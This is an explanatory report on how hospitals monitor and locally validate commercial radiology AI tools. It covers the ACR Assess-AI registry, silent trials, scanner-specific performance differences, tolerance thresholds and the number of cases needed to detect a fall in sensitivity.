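The American College of Radiology introduced Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring imaging AI, in late 2024. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* and an article by college staff and officers, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten's *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (2026), describe how it works:

1. The hospital installs ACR Connect, free software that runs on its own server or private cloud and links to its image archive, reporting system and AI tools.
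2. For each examination, the hospital sends the tool's result, the radiologist's report, patient demographics, and details of the scan such as the equipment and protocol. The software helps to remove identifying details, but the hospital is responsible for making sure they are gone. The examination date stays in.
3. A commercial large language model reads the report and answers a set question, such as whether the radiologist reported a brain bleed. The college calls the answer "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked it.
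4. The registry compares this answer with the tool's result and counts how often they agree (concordance) and disagree (discordance).
5. The hospital receives a dashboard that compares its concordance rate with the national rate and with similar hospitals.
6. If discordance rises, staff match the anonymous cases back to patients within the hospital's own network. They can then view the images, the report and the tool's output together to find the cause.

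Each hospital's comparison covers one product and one use, and the registry updates it monthly. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) shows a chart with the hospital's rate beside the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. Hospitals cannot see other organisations' results.

A concordance rate can hide a serious loss of sensitivity. If every report is correct in the example hospital's ordinary month, the tool agrees with the radiologists on 938 of 1,000 scans, or 93.8%. If the tool missed 10 bleeds a month instead of 5, agreement would fall only to 93.3%. The extra misses would appear among the discordant cases, so the hospital needs to review those cases as well as the rate.

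The national comparison would not reveal a faulty update that reached every hospital in the same week, because the national rate would fall along with each hospital's own. A hospital would have to compare its results with its own earlier months to see the change.

Participation appears to be small so far. The undated Radiology Business article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were joining. A national rate for one product could therefore come from very few hospitals. The college has published an account of the registry's technical design but does not appear to have published results on how tools perform.

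The American College of Radiology lists brain bleeds, pulmonary embolism, collapsed lungs, blocked brain arteries, neck fractures and breast density among the registry's uses. The list does not include breast cancer detection, the subject of most published research on changes in performance. In July 2026 the college said it was also working on a way to assess models that draft whole reports.

### From recognition to accreditation

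The American College of Radiology has run a recognition programme called ARCH-AI since June 2024. A facility qualifies by attesting that it has a governance group, an inventory, local testing and monitoring. According to an undated Radiology Business article, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined.

On 1 December 2026 the college announced a formal accreditation programme, which will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. The college plans to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation is available, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

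Accreditation should be stronger evidence than a facility's own statement, because peer reviewers will examine what the facility does. But it depends on finding enough reviewers who know the subject. Accreditation would show that a hospital has a sound process for monitoring its tools, though a tool could still perform badly there. No federal rule requires facilities to take part.

### Hospital, supplier, platform or registry

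Hospitals already divide the work in different ways. Of the 95 that reported monitoring in the survey by The Pew Charitable Trusts, 20% did it themselves, 16% relied on the supplier, 45% did both and 9% had some other arrangement. The main options compare as follows:

| Who monitors | Cost or staff time | Independence | Access to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Staff time, sometimes unpaid; no good estimate of hours | Independent of the supplier, but staff may defend a tool they chose | Best, with later scans, pathology and patient records |
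| Supplier | No separate price reported; the hospital still has to share data | None, since it sells the tool | Only what hospitals share |
| Platform company | No price reported | Partial, since it may earn money from the tools it carries | Depends on its links to hospital records |
| Assess-AI | $500 to register, plus a fee of $1,500 to $12,500 depending on size; staff time to install it and review cases | Independent of suppliers | Radiology reports only, unless the hospital investigates further |

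The staff hours needed for monitoring depend mostly on how the hospital reads its reports. At the example hospital, checking all 1,000 head CT reports by hand at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours a month. Reviewing the 62 scans on which the tool and the reports disagree, at five minutes each, would take about five more. A hospital with ten tools instead of one would need to automate the reading or check only a sample. Assess-AI automates the reading but leaves reviewing the disagreements to the hospital. Coombs and colleagues say that staff time is concentrated around installation and later changes, such as scanner upgrades, but give no figure in hours.

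Suppliers can compare many sites, but they have a reason to interpret doubtful results in their own favour. One interviewee told Chow and colleagues that hospitals can't leave suppliers "to mark their own homework". Most interviewees thought hospitals and suppliers should share the responsibility. Two thought suppliers should compensate hospitals for their data and expert time, for example with a discount or paid research time.

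Some suppliers are now working with groups of hospitals. In August 2026 twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, which makes the bleed detector used in the 37-practice study of false positives. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that the members will share evidence and lessons about governance. Sharing these could spread useful experience, but a consortium that includes Aidoc is not an independent check on Aidoc's tools.

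Platform companies run several suppliers' tools through one system, so they are well placed to count scans, failures and flags for every tool. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that a platform may provide dashboards, usage logs and incident reporting. It advises hospitals to establish which company produces the monitoring data, because otherwise the platform company and the tool's supplier might each leave it to the other.

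Several hospitals could also share a monitoring service. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulated trial at two NHS trusts, using archived chest X-rays and two commercial products. Each trust processed its data locally, which avoided pooling patient records. The tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings. Agreement between the tools and radiologists was steady at one trust but rose over three months at the other. In live use, a rise like that could mean that a tool had improved or that radiologists had begun to defer to it. A supplier, platform or registry that sees only the tool's results and the reports could not tell which had happened, but the hospital could check pathology or later scans.

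For most hospitals, the best arrangement is therefore to keep the decisions and the outcome checks in-house, get operational data from the supplier or platform, and use a registry for comparison if one covers the tool.

### Can smaller practices do this?

The American College of Radiology warned the FDA that small practices might have to trust the manufacturer. The warning was reasonable, because a practice with three radiologists is unlikely to have even one data scientist. Larger institutions can have more support. Cook and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic team that has been dedicated to bringing imaging AI into practice since 2019.

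The college's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, argues that a registry can close much of this gap. She told Radiology Business that the college built Assess-AI on its existing accreditation systems so that small and rural practices would have the same access as large ones. The smallest practices pay the lowest fee, $1,500. The practice parameter also lets one person fill several roles and allows help from a parent organisation, a supplier or a regional group.

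The fee is probably a smaller obstacle than the work left to staff. Someone still has to connect the software to the practice's systems, check that reports contain no names and investigate discordant cases. Some of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed favoured regional networks, which could share expertise and build common test sets. But one warned that regional directives may not match what a local department needs.

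The Royal College of Radiologists is more optimistic about working alone, saying that where automated systems are lacking, a targeted manual review can give equivalent assurance on a smaller scale. That is reasonable for finding a broken data feed or a repeated type of error, but much less so for measuring sensitivity. A practice that performs 100 head CTs a month might see five bleeds in that time. Detecting a five-point fall in sensitivity requires about 680 bleeds from before the fall and as many from after it, and the practice would need more than 11 years to collect each set.

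Small practices therefore need pooled data to detect a slow decline. To check for sudden faults at their own site, they can count the tool's flags each month, which normally number about ten per 100 scans.

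## Testing a tool on local patients before use

Local validation means testing a tool with a hospital's own patients, scanners and workflow before relying on it. The test can show that a tool is a poor fit for the hospital before the tool affects anyone's care, and it gives the hospital a baseline for comparing later results. A thorough test needs more confirmed cases than a small hospital sees in a year, so people disagree about whether every hospital should do one.

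### Advertised and local accuracy

A regulator's review covers the scans the manufacturer submitted, and hospitals often cannot find out how closely those scans resemble their own. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% gave a sample size (median 300), 18.4% reported the study sites (median four), and 4.5% reported patients' demographic characteristics.

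Published studies don't replace testing a tool on local patients. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% for 13 commercial tools that detect brain bleeds. Those figures come from different hospitals, so they reflect differences between patients as well as between tools. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* by running three tools on the same 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. All three had a CE mark and FDA clearance and ran at their suppliers' default settings. Radiologists confirmed a bleed in 176 of the scans.

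| Tool | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Bleeds missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 90.3% (85.0–94.3%) | 17 | 39 | 80% |
| Unnamed tool A | 61.4% (53.7–68.6%) | 68 | 105 | 51% |
| Unnamed tool B | 63.6% (56.1–70.7%) | 64 | 94 | 54% |

The radiologist who first read each scan, typically a trainee, found 86.4% of the bleeds. Two of the three tools did far worse than the radiologists they would have helped, and the gap between those two and Aidoc is much too wide to be due to chance. The study covers one hospital with scanners from one manufacturer, and the suppliers processed the images themselves. Two suppliers asked to stay anonymous, so other hospitals can't use the results to avoid their products.

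A tool can also be as sensitive and specific as advertised and still give mostly false alarms at a hospital where the condition is less common. Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, describe a tool for blocked brain arteries that one hospital used in its emergency department for 27 days in September 2021. Sensitivity was 100%, above the manufacturer's figure, and specificity was 92%. The manufacturer had reported a positive predictive value of 95% to 98%, but the hospital's was 33% because only 4.1% of its patients had a blockage, compared with 45% to 62% in the manufacturer's data. Radiologists concluded that the tool was inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it.

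Only two of 48 patients had a blockage, and the tool flagged both of them and four others. A tool that finds only half of all blockages would still find two out of two a quarter of the time, so the 100% detection rate is very weak evidence that the tool rarely misses one. Scaringi and colleagues attribute the tool's removal to a cognitive bias, which seems only partly right, since two false alarms for each real one are a burden on whoever answers them. But one false alarm a week may be a small burden if a stroke is treated sooner. The hospital could have weighed the false alarms against faster treatment before installation if someone had recalculated the advertised figure for its own patients.

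Some products do well in independent tests. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* reports high sensitivity and specificity for an Aidoc tool that detects lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons. Among 5,042 patients at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, the tool found 11 clots missing from the original reports. Other results are mixed. The American College of Radiology (2023) describes a study at two US centres in which two stroke tools matched the sensitivity their manufacturers reported in the large arteries but did worse in smaller ones. All of these products had passed a regulator's review, so a hospital could not have used that review to predict which result to expect.

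### Checking the intended use

A hospital can do the easiest check without any scans, by comparing the tool's approved use with its own patients, the examinations staff will send to the tool and the scanners that produce them.

This check would have caught the problem in the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of the child with a brain bleed at a hospital whose triage tool covered only adults. An accuracy test on adult scans would have given good results and missed the problem, because the danger came from what staff assumed about scans the tool did not cover. In the College's account, the department kept the tool for adults and changed its reporting system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list, which it could have done before installing the tool.

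The College advises hospitals to get the supplier to confirm in writing which patients and uses it trained and validated the tool for. The College also mentions a 2022 public warning from the American College of Radiology about a tool that had failed to detect a bleed in a child.

The reason for the scan matters too. *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm* tested a commercial tool on 130 chest CTs ordered to look for a lung clot and 63 ordered for other reasons. The tool found 8 of 15 clots in the first group and 1 of 7 in the second. With so few clots, the difference could be due to chance, but even the better result is poor. A department that ran the tool on every chest CT would have had little reason to trust a negative result. Coombs and colleagues suggest treating any extension to scans ordered for other reasons as a new use that needs its own acceptance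 test.

A licence gives little assurance that a tool will work with a particular hospital's scanners. The hospital should ask which scanners produced the training and test images, and whether they included its own scanner model and software version.

### Consecutive or enriched cases

A hospital can test a tool on consecutive cases, meaning every eligible scan over some period, or on an enriched set, to which staff have added extra scans that show the condition. Enriched sets save a lot of work. To include 100 bleeds, the example hospital would need about 2,000 consecutive scans, or two months' work. It could instead take 100 bleeds from its archive and add 100 normal scans. If the tool has 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity, the results would be:

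| Test set | Bleeds | Scans without a bleed | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched | 100 | 100 | 90 | 6 | 94% |
| Consecutive | 100 | 1,900 | 90 | 114 | 44% |

Sensitivity is the same in both rows, but measuring it with the enriched set takes only a tenth as many scans. The hospital cannot use the enriched set's positive predictive value until it recalculates it from the measured sensitivity and specificity and its own prevalence of 5%, which brings it back to 44%.

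Published studies can mislead in the same way even when nobody enriched the test set on purpose. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, 62.7% of the scans showed a bleed because the hospital was a referral centre, which may have inflated the predictive values, according to the paper. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the positive predictive value of such tools at roughly 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients.

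The recalculated positive predictive value is still imprecise if the test included few normal scans, because they give only a rough estimate of specificity. If the tool correctly leaves 94 of 100 normal scans unflagged, its true specificity could be from about 87% to 97%. At 5% prevalence, positive predictive value could then be between 27% and 63%. Testing the tool on the 950 scans without a bleed from an ordinary month at the example hospital would narrow that range to between 38% and 50%.

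A tool's measured sensitivity also depends on how staff pick the positive cases. In Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*, Bibb Allen of the American College of Radiology recommends an enriched set that includes cases the radiologists found hard. Hard cases help find a tool's weak spots, but they lower its measured sensitivity, just as a set of large, obvious bleeds would raise it. To estimate what share of its ordinary bleeds the tool will catch, a hospital should test it on every confirmed bleed from a fixed period and report the hard cases separately.

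The best design probably uses both kinds of set. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, did this for seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester that were preparing to use Annalise's chest X-ray tool to prioritise X-rays showing possible lung cancer for reporting. They measured the tool's sensitivity on X-rays from 1,282 patients with known cancer. They also ran it on 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by GPs to see how often it would flag ordinary patients.

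The second set didn't need labels because Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of those patients had a visible cancer and calculated specificity from that. Changing the assumption to 0.5% or 2% moved specificity by only about a percentage point. Positive predictive value is much more sensitive to the assumption and would range from about 2% to 9%. The first set left out cancers that the original radiologist had not reported as abnormal, so the study can't show whether the tool would catch cancers that radiologists miss.

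### The reference standard and the number of cases

The hospital should decide what counts as a correct answer before anyone sees the tool's results. That decision can change the measured sensitivity more than the choice of tool does. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) used CT to check 1,707 chest X-rays and found 3,573 abnormalities. They excluded the 45% that were not visible on the X-rays when they calculated sensitivity. A tool that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% by that standard, but 44% if every abnormality on CT counted.

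Hospitals can seldom afford expert review of every scan. In Stockholm, Järlevi and colleagues reviewed only the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or tool had marked as positive or uncertain, and accepted the other 3,517 as normal. This shortcut is reasonable, but it counts a scan as normal if every radiologist and tool missed a bleed. The risk is greater at a hospital with one tool and one report per scan than it was in Stockholm, where two radiologists and three tools had assessed each scan.

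The number of positive cases largely determines how much the test can show. If the tool finds 90% of the bleeds in the sample, the uncertainty at the example hospital would be:

| Bleeds in the test | Consecutive scans needed | Time needed | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1 month | 79–96% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2 months | 83–94% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 4 months | 85–93% |
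| 400 | 8,000 | 8 months | 87–93% |

One month of testing would be enough to reject a tool like the two unnamed ones in Stockholm, but not to distinguish a tool with 90% sensitivity from one with 82%. Doubling the sample from 200 bleeds to 400 adds little for deciding whether to start using a tool, although detecting a later fall in sensitivity of a few percentage points takes many more cases.

### Running the tool silently

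In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool analyses new scans as they arrive but clinicians don't see the results. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines the approach as prospective testing in the intended setting that does not affect patients' care or the hospital's operations. The Royal College of Radiologists' example audit, for a tool that detects collapsed lungs, starts with a silent trial. Staff compare the tool's results with the radiologists' reports, and an expert looks at the disagreements.

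A silent trial tests the connection that delivers scans to the tool as well as the software itself. A test on archived images does not check that connection if someone loads the images by hand. Scans may fail to reach the tool, or the tool may be unable to process them. In *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion*, Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius (2026) tested an Aidoc stroke tool on 3,031 scans from a ten-hospital region and got no valid output for 227 of them (7.5%). On the scans it could analyse, the tool's sensitivity was 81.7%, about the same as that of the radiologists' reports (81.2%), but this comparison leaves out the patients whose scans produced no valid output.

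Because radiologists work without the tool's help during the trial, staff can count the cases it would have added. The College defines the enhanced detection rate as the number of confirmed cases that the tool found and the report missed, divided by all confirmed cases. Andersson and colleagues found 42 such cases among 224 blockages, a rate of 18.8%. A tool that is as sensitive as the radiologists but misses exactly the same cases has a rate of zero, and can help only by speeding things up.

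During the trial, someone should review the disagreements within a day or so, because finding a missed bleed two months later, when staff analyse the results, does not help the patient.

Hospitals have to work out many of the details themselves, since the scoping review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, describes the method as useful but not yet standardised. A silent trial also can't show how radiologists will react to the tool, and they may dismiss its correct flags or accept its wrong ones. It can be followed by a short supervised pilot in which radiologists see the tool's results. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* suggests using a pilot to judge usability and effects on the organisation as well as accuracy.

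### Scanners, ages and other subgroups

An AI tool can perform well overall but badly on a single machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The study included three types of machine, all covered by the tool's licence. The tool scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers first applied one threshold to all the machines, then chose a separate one for each.

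| Machine | Median score | Flagged at the shared threshold | Cancers found at the shared threshold | Cancers found at the machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that limited training on Philips images explains the poor result, though they could not rule out other technical causes.

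A hospital can calculate the first two columns of figures without knowing who had cancer. The difference in flag rates is unmistakable with several thousand mammograms per machine, and a few hundred would have been enough to see it. Comparing flag rates and scores between scanners is therefore a sensible first step for any hospital. A low flag rate helps staff decide which scanner to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool is missing disease, because the patients may differ.

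Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of two unnamed chest X-ray tools. It detected 72.3% of visible fluid collections around the lungs on standard X-rays, but only 44.7% on X-rays from portable machines. The other tool did almost as well on portable X-rays (82.6%) as on standard ones (85.6%). Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so a hospital that tested the weaker tool mainly on outpatients would overestimate how well it worked in intensive care.

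Measuring sensitivity by subgroup takes far more cases than measuring flag rates. If the example hospital divides 100 bleeds equally among three scanners and the tool finds 30 of 33 on one of them, its sensitivity there could be from 76% to 97%. Dividing the cases again by age, sex and ethnicity would leave very few in each group. The Royal College recommends that departments contribute to national or multicentre studies of bias where they can, instead of attempting large analyses alone. A hospital should still check any group in which it has a specific reason to expect the tool to perform poorly, such as very old patients or those with recent brain surgery.

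### Accept, adjust or reject

Coombs and colleagues advise setting minimum performance levels before the test and putting the tool into use only after it meets them. Without these minimums, a department that has already paid for a tool may be inclined to accept a result of 82%.

Adjustment often means moving the operating point. In Manchester it meant choosing which of the tool's 124 possible findings should send an X-ray up the queue. Bramley and colleagues compared three sets of findings:

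| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | GP X-rays flagged | Estimated positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 2.6% |

The clinicians chose the middle option. Going from 32 findings to 41 would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 cancers but nearly doubled the number of priority X-rays. More than a third of patients would then have had priority, which would have made prioritising them much less useful. Staff of Annalise and of Sectra, whose platform ran the tool, co-wrote the study, but any supplier would find it hard to disguise the trade-off in the table.

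A hospital can adjust a tool only if it has access to the tool's settings or scores. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not recalibrate either of their chest X-ray tools for the site because the scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both.

Some tools remain unsuitable after adjustment. In Switzerland, setting a separate threshold for the Philips machine raised the number of cancers the tool found from 23 to 27 of 35, but the programme's radiologists had found 33. The 27 is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same mammograms. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to withdraw AI from a particular machine. In Grampian, by contrast, new operating points removed most of the excess recalls. Rejecting a tool on one scanner and accepting it on the others is a good outcome of a local test, as long as staff know which scans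 the tool covers.

### Should every hospital validate every tool?

Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, an international project on silent trials, wants these trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to the Australian eye-care magazine mivision. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* gives the main reason, which is that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

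Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity for lung nodules and masses ranged from 58% to 83% between hospitals, and its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 69%. Some of that variation must be chance, because one hospital had only eight patients with a nodule or mass. Much of the variation in predictive value will also reflect prevalence, which ranged from 4% to 19%, and any hospital can adjust for that with a simple calculation.

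The first argument against testing at every site is that it would repeat work. The Stockholm comparison shows that these tools should be tested independently, but one good test of three products could serve many hospitals if the suppliers agreed to be named. The Swiss result concerns a type of machine, so other programmes with the same machine could use it too. Sites need their own tests only for the remaining differences in patients, scanning protocols and data connections.

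Local testing also takes staff time. Allen recommends it but says that IT teams in many community hospitals are already at full capacity.

The small samples worry me less as a waste of effort than as a source of wrong decisions.

Suppose a hospital tests a tool for detecting bleeds on 20 scans with known bleeds and rejects it if it finds fewer than 17. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test 13% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass it 23% of the time. A practice that sees five bleeds a month would need four months to collect even 20 cases.

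Hospitals would need to repeat fewer tests if suppliers published more of their monitoring results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 173 products with a CE mark, notes that suppliers don't have to publish the results of the monitoring that EU law requires. Results broken down by scanner model and type of hospital would let a new customer see how the tool had performed at hospitals like its own.

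### Regional tests and short acceptance checks

Hospitals that use the same tool can test it together. The ten hospitals in Andersson and colleagues' study collected 224 cases of blockage between March and July 2024, an average of about 22 each. A single hospital could not have learned much from 22 cases, but together the hospitals measured sensitivity to within about five percentage points. Manchester's seven trusts also pooled their work, and Bramley and colleagues offer other NHS hospitals the spreadsheet they used to compare settings.

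A pooled result, like an average flag rate, can hide one bad site, so each hospital still needs its own short check. The check should confirm the intended use and make sure that scans from every scanner reach the tool and that results reach the right people. Coombs and colleagues include the delivery of results in acceptance testing, along with the route for escalating urgent findings. For a few weeks, staff can also count flags on each scanner and review every flagged scan by hand, much like the Royal College's simpler audit.

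At a practice with 100 head CTs a month, a tool that normally flags about 10% of scans should flag between 4 and 16. Thirty flags would suggest a serious mismatch with the scanner or its settings. The count would not reveal low sensitivity, because a tool that found three of the month's five bleeds would produce only two fewer flags than one that found all five. To judge sensitivity, the practice has to rely on the regional test result, which is less reliable the more the practice's scanners and patients differ from those in that test.

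## Setting tolerance thresholds

A tolerance threshold is a limit, which a hospital sets in advance, on how much performance can change before the hospital must act. To set one, the hospital needs a baseline and must decide how large a fall it can accept. It also needs enough cases to tell a real fall from chance. Professional bodies tell hospitals to set limits but almost never say what the limits should be.

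### Four possible baselines

The example hospital could judge its bleed tool against any of four figures:

| Baseline | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's claim | 95% | Comes from other hospitals' patients |
| Local validation result | 90% | Can make a poor starting level look acceptable |
| Radiologists' own performance | 86% | Needs a reference standard other than their reports |
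| Level derived from harm | 84% | Depends on a judgement about how bad a miss is |

If the hospital measured the tool against the manufacturer's claimed 95%, a tool that had found 90% of bleeds since the first day would keep setting off alarms even though its performance hadn't changed. The manufacturer's figure is more useful at installation. *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for hospital physicists, recommends testing a new tool against the manufacturer's specification and then on the hospital's own data. The results become the baseline for routine checks.

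A local baseline is best for detecting change because it comes from the hospital's own patients and scanners. But a hospital that compares a tool only with its earlier performance cannot tell whether the tool was poor from the start. One of the unnamed tools in the Stockholm comparison found 61% of bleeds, and it could continue at that rate for years without crossing a limit set five percentage points below its baseline.

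Resetting the baseline causes a similar problem. The IAEA advises hospitals to repeat the local tests after major changes, which produces a new baseline each time. If three updates each lower sensitivity by three points, the tool falls from 90% to 81% without breaching a five-point limit. The hospital should keep comparing the tool with the original baseline as well.

Whether radiologists' performance is a suitable baseline depends on the tool's job. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* suggests that a triage tool should have near-perfect sensitivity, while a tool that replaces the second reader in breast screening need only match a human reader. The hospital also needs a reference standard independent of the radiologists' reports, because radiologists judged against their own reports score 100% by definition.

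A small study can fail to detect that a tool performs worse than radiologists. In the Swiss mammography study, Blum and colleagues compared the AI tool with the programme's usual double reading. On the Philips machine, using the shared threshold, the cancer detection rate would have fallen from 5.73 to 3.99 per 1,000 women, a 30% drop that was not statistically significant. A programme that accepted any tool "not significantly worse" than its radiologists would have accepted this one. A programme therefore needs to decide beforehand how large a drop it will accept.

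The fourth baseline starts from that decision. Suppose the example hospital's clinicians consider one missed bleed as bad as 20 false flags, and will accept a decline in performance equivalent to 60 extra false flags a month. They can then tolerate three more misses a month, so that 8 of 50 bleeds are missed and sensitivity is 84%. Or they can accept 60 more false flags with no extra misses, which lowers specificity from 94% to about 88%. If they considered a miss only ten times as bad as a false flag, they could tolerate six more misses a month, which would lower sensitivity to 78%.

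One published rule sets this exchange rate implicitly. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, an expert group set the target sensitivity at the point where gaining one more percentage point would raise the flag rate by more than one point. At the example hospital, one point of sensitivity is half a bleed a month and one point of flag rate is ten scans, so the rule would allow up to 20 extra flags for each additional bleed found. In the quiet month, with 20 bleeds instead of 50, it would allow up to 50 extra flags per additional bleed. Clinicians may not want the exchange rate to change with prevalence.

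Estimates of harm can also depend on behaviour that nobody has measured. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines the effects of letting AI rule out some screening mammograms. The values it uses for one critical input, from 10% to 70%, had to be hypothetical, and it recommends studies of how radiologists perform on the mammograms that AI does not rule out.

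For most tools, the local validation result is the best baseline for detecting a change, and the harm-based figure is the best absolute minimum for performance. Radiologists' performance is a useful check on whether that minimum is reasonable.

### Published limits

Few hospitals or professional bodies have published numerical limits. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves local governance meetings to set sample sizes and limits in proportion to clinical risk. In its one example, disagreement between radiologists and a tool for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, and the hospital responds by reviewing the cases and monitoring the tool more closely. The College does not justify those percentages. A hospital would need about 250 cases in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting such a rise.

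The American College of Radiology wants practices to agree on acceptable performance before they test a tool, and to record the conditions under which they would withdraw it. The College gives no numerical thresholds, and neither does SIIM's summary of a 2024 webinar at which three organisations described their monitoring.

Most of the limits that hospitals and researchers report are for measures other than accuracy. At Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues use counts from previous years to set limits for how often each in-house tool runs. They set limits for scan settings and patient characteristics using the data from which they developed the tools. Weekly counts revealed that two tools had stopped receiving scans, but such counts cannot show that a tool has begun to miss disease.

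The simulated trial in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used an alarm designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. At the example hospital, the odds would halve if the flag rate fell from 10.2% to about 5.4%. But if the bleed tool missed every bleed and still raised its 57 false flags, the flag rate would fall only to 5.7%, a slightly smaller drop than the alarm was designed to detect.

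The clearest limit on accuracy comes from Moscow, where researchers allowed a mammography tool to score up to 10% below the developer's figure. With 100 test mammograms, chance alone can move measured accuracy by about seven points either way, so a much tighter limit would have caused frequent false alarms.

Contracts with suppliers and EU manufacturers' surveillance plans may contain other limits, but these documents are seldom public.

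### How many cases a limit needs

If the tool detects 45 of 50 bleeds in one month at the example hospital, its observed sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A single month at 84% is therefore weak evidence that the tool has changed.

The number of bleeds the hospital needs depends mostly on the size of the fall it wants to detect. The usual approximation is:

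n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of confirmed bleeds, p₀ is the baseline sensitivity and p₁ is the lower sensitivity that the hospital wants to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for a fall and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if sensitivity has not changed. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

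n = [1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 69

The table applies the formula to the example hospital, to a small practice with five bleeds a month, and to a breast screening programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women.

| Fall from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Example hospital | Small practice | Women screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 6 weeks | 14 months | 11,500 |
| 85% | About 250 | 5 months | 4 years | 42,000 |
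| 87% | About 670 | 13 months | 11 years | 112,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. The formula gives 250 bleeds for a five-point fall, far fewer than the 680 before and 680 after needed to compare two periods, mainly because it treats the 90% baseline as exact. If the baseline came from 200 bleeds, the true figure could be anywhere from 85% to 93%, so the hospital should treat these numbers as minimums.

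Because misses are counted in whole numbers, the error rates also shift slightly. With 69 bleeds, the hospital could investigate if the tool missed 12 or more. That rule would give a false alarm 4% of the time and detect a fall in sensitivity to 80% about 75% of the time.

A hospital must also choose what the test has to prove. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose that hospitals set a tolerance, τ, for the largest fall that is clinically acceptable. The alarm sounds only when the data show that:

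baseline performance − current performance > τ

With a baseline sensitivity of 90% and a tolerance of five points, the example hospital would need convincing evidence that sensitivity was below 85% before raising an alarm. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the hospital would need about 340 bleeds, or nearly seven months of data, for an 80% chance of an alarm. Testing for any fall below 90% would take six weeks. The quicker test is better for deciding when to investigate, because misses can harm patients during the longer wait.

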